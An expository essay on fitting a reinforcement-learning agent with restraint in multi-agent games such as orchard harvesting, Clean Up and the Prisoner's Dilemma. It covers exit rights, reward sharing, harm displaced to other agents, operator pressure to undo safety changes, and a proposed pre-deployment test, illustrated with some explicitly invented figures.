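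An agent that can leave a bad partner needs less information, and leaving doesn't violate a ban on harm. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an average of ten rounds, an unconditional cooperator scored 0 against a defector, which scored 50. If the cooperator can leave after the first round and earn 1 per round elsewhere, it gets 9.

The right to leave limits each agent's loss, but it deters defectors only if new partners are scarce or can learn about the defector's past. A defector that finds a new cooperator every round still earns 50, and ten cooperators each lose one round instead of one cooperator losing ten.

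Random matching also protects a harmless agent. In the hawk-dove game used by Bouteiller and colleagues, two doves get 1 each, while a hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing. If two hawks that meet lose 2 each, then at equilibrium the population plays hawk a third of the time. An agent that always plays dove then averages 2/3, the same as a hawk. If the agent instead meets one partner repeatedly, that partner can learn to play hawk every time, leaving the agent with nothing.

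However, random matching removes the opportunities that shaping relies on, because an agent that rarely meets the same partner twice can't reward or punish it. Random matching is therefore better suited to agents that aren't allowed to retaliate than to agents that are.

The platform could also require agents to share rewards. Willis and colleagues trained seven selfish agents and then made them exchange more and more of their rewards until the group did as well as it could. To reach that point, the agents could keep at most about 29–33% of their own rewards in Commons Harvest and 25–29% in Clean Up. These estimates come from five training runs per game.

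In one recording of Clean Up after training, an agent had become a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples. Suppose the other six agents collected 100 apples each, and every agent kept 29% of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others. The cleaner would receive 71 and each harvester about 88. Without the exchange, the cleaner would receive nothing and each harvester 100.

An agent that joined the exchange alone would give away 71% of its reward and receive nothing back, so reward transfers are an option for a platform or a group of companies but not for a developer acting alone.

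### When restraint only moves the harm

Even if the agent can afford to be restrained, its restraint may not reduce the total harm. The incumbents may take whatever it leaves.

Suppose eight agents harvest a patch of 100 apples. Before the retrofit, each agent picks as many apples as its speed allows, and they share the apples equally if there are too few for that. After the retrofit, one agent picks only 3.

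| Most that one agent can pick | Total picked before | Total picked after | Apples the retrofitted agent gives up | Apples left because of the retrofit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 88 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 13 | 100 | 94 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 9.5 | 0 |

If the incumbents are already picking as fast as they can and some apples remain, every apple the agent spares stays on the trees. If they have plenty of spare capacity, they take every apple the agent spares, and its sacrifice doesn't help the trees. In the middle case, the incumbents take 3.5 of the 9.5 spared apples, but the remaining 6 could still save a patch that would never recover if stripped bare.

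Incumbents that keep learning might learn to harvest faster or to drive the restrained agent away, and either change could move the orchard to a different row of the table.

Willis and colleagues found that restraint helped the group in Commons Harvest. When they mixed agents with fixed cooperative and selfish policies, each additional cooperator raised the group's total return, although it always earned less than a selfish agent would have in its place. But when Guo and colleagues had language models play an orchard game, a single cooperator could not prevent the group from using up the apples, so a developer would need to test whether one agent's restraint helps in a given environment.

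Some harms are harder to displace. If the agent stops firing its beam at a neighbour, another agent will not necessarily fire instead. But the neighbour then has more time to harvest or fire at others, so even a ban on attacks can have indirect effects.

### Pressure to undo the change

An agent's operator, the person or company that uses it, may care more about the agent's reward than about the harm it avoids. If the reward falls after an update, the operator may reverse the update or switch to another agent, as the simulated users of Willis, Zhao and colleagues do. Waymo's shift towards assertive driving shows that a company may give up some restraint for commercial reasons.

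Judging a retrofit by its early results makes a reversal more likely. A cooperative agent may have to wait for its partners to learn. In the Stag Hunt, it hunted alone for up to 47 rounds before its partner joined in, so an operator who reviewed it after 20 rounds would see only the loss. An operator who updates one copy would also not see the benefit of updating them all.

But a safety change is meant to reduce harm, and a developer may reasonably accept a known loss of reward to achieve that. The relevant figure is how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of harm it prevents. In the first row of the orchard table, it gives up one apple for every apple left on the trees. In the second, it gives up about 1.6. In the third, the retrofit saves no apples, so protecting the trees can't justify any loss of reward.

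Displaced harm is therefore a better reason to reverse a retrofit than lost reward. A developer can reduce pressure to reverse the retrofit by deciding in advance how large a loss it will accept and explaining why to operators. It can also keep the restriction out of the settings that operators control, though they could still choose a competitor's agent.

### A test before deployment

Before deploying a retrofitted agent, the developer should check whether its restraint lowers its own reward. Willis and colleagues found that Externality Mushrooms, which looks like a social dilemma, did not meet their definition of one. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone was generally better for the agent too, because more of them then grew and the agent benefited again when others ate them.

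If there is a real conflict, the developer can compare the old and new agents as follows:

1. Put the old agent in its usual position among frozen copies of the incumbents, then replace it with the new one. Use the same starting conditions for both, and repeat the runs to average out chance.
2. Let the incumbents learn beside the new agent. Let another set of copies learn for equally long beside the old agent, since their behaviour may change anyway.
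3. Freeze the new agent and train one incumbent specifically to exploit it, as Aghajohari and colleagues did with their search program.
4. Repeat the tests with as many updated copies as the agent is likely to meet in use.

Throughout, the developer should record every agent's return and every harm, including harms that incumbents do to one another. These invented results from the eight-agent orchard show why:

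| | Old agent, frozen incumbents | New agent, frozen incumbents | Old agent, learning incumbents | New agent, learning incumbents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's apples | 45 | 40 | 45 | 34 |
| Average incumbent's apples | 35 | 38 | 35 | 40 |
| Shots fired by the agent | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Shots fired by incumbents | 60 | 61 | 60 | 70 |
| Total shots | 72 | 61 | 72 | 70 |

With frozen incumbents, the retrofit prevents 11 shots for a loss of 5 apples, which looks worthwhile. Once the incumbents learn, it prevents only 2 shots for a loss of 11 apples. The loss per prevented shot rises from less than half an apple to 5.5 apples. A developer who recorded only the agent's own shots would miss this difference, because those shots fall from 12 to 0 in both cases.

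Developers often won't have copies of the incumbents, since these belong to other companies. They could train substitutes on records of the incumbents' behaviour, which might be good enough for the frozen test. But substitutes may not learn as the real incumbents do, so they should also release the agent on a small scale and keep recording returns and harms. A small release tends to understate any benefit that depends on updated copies meeting one another.
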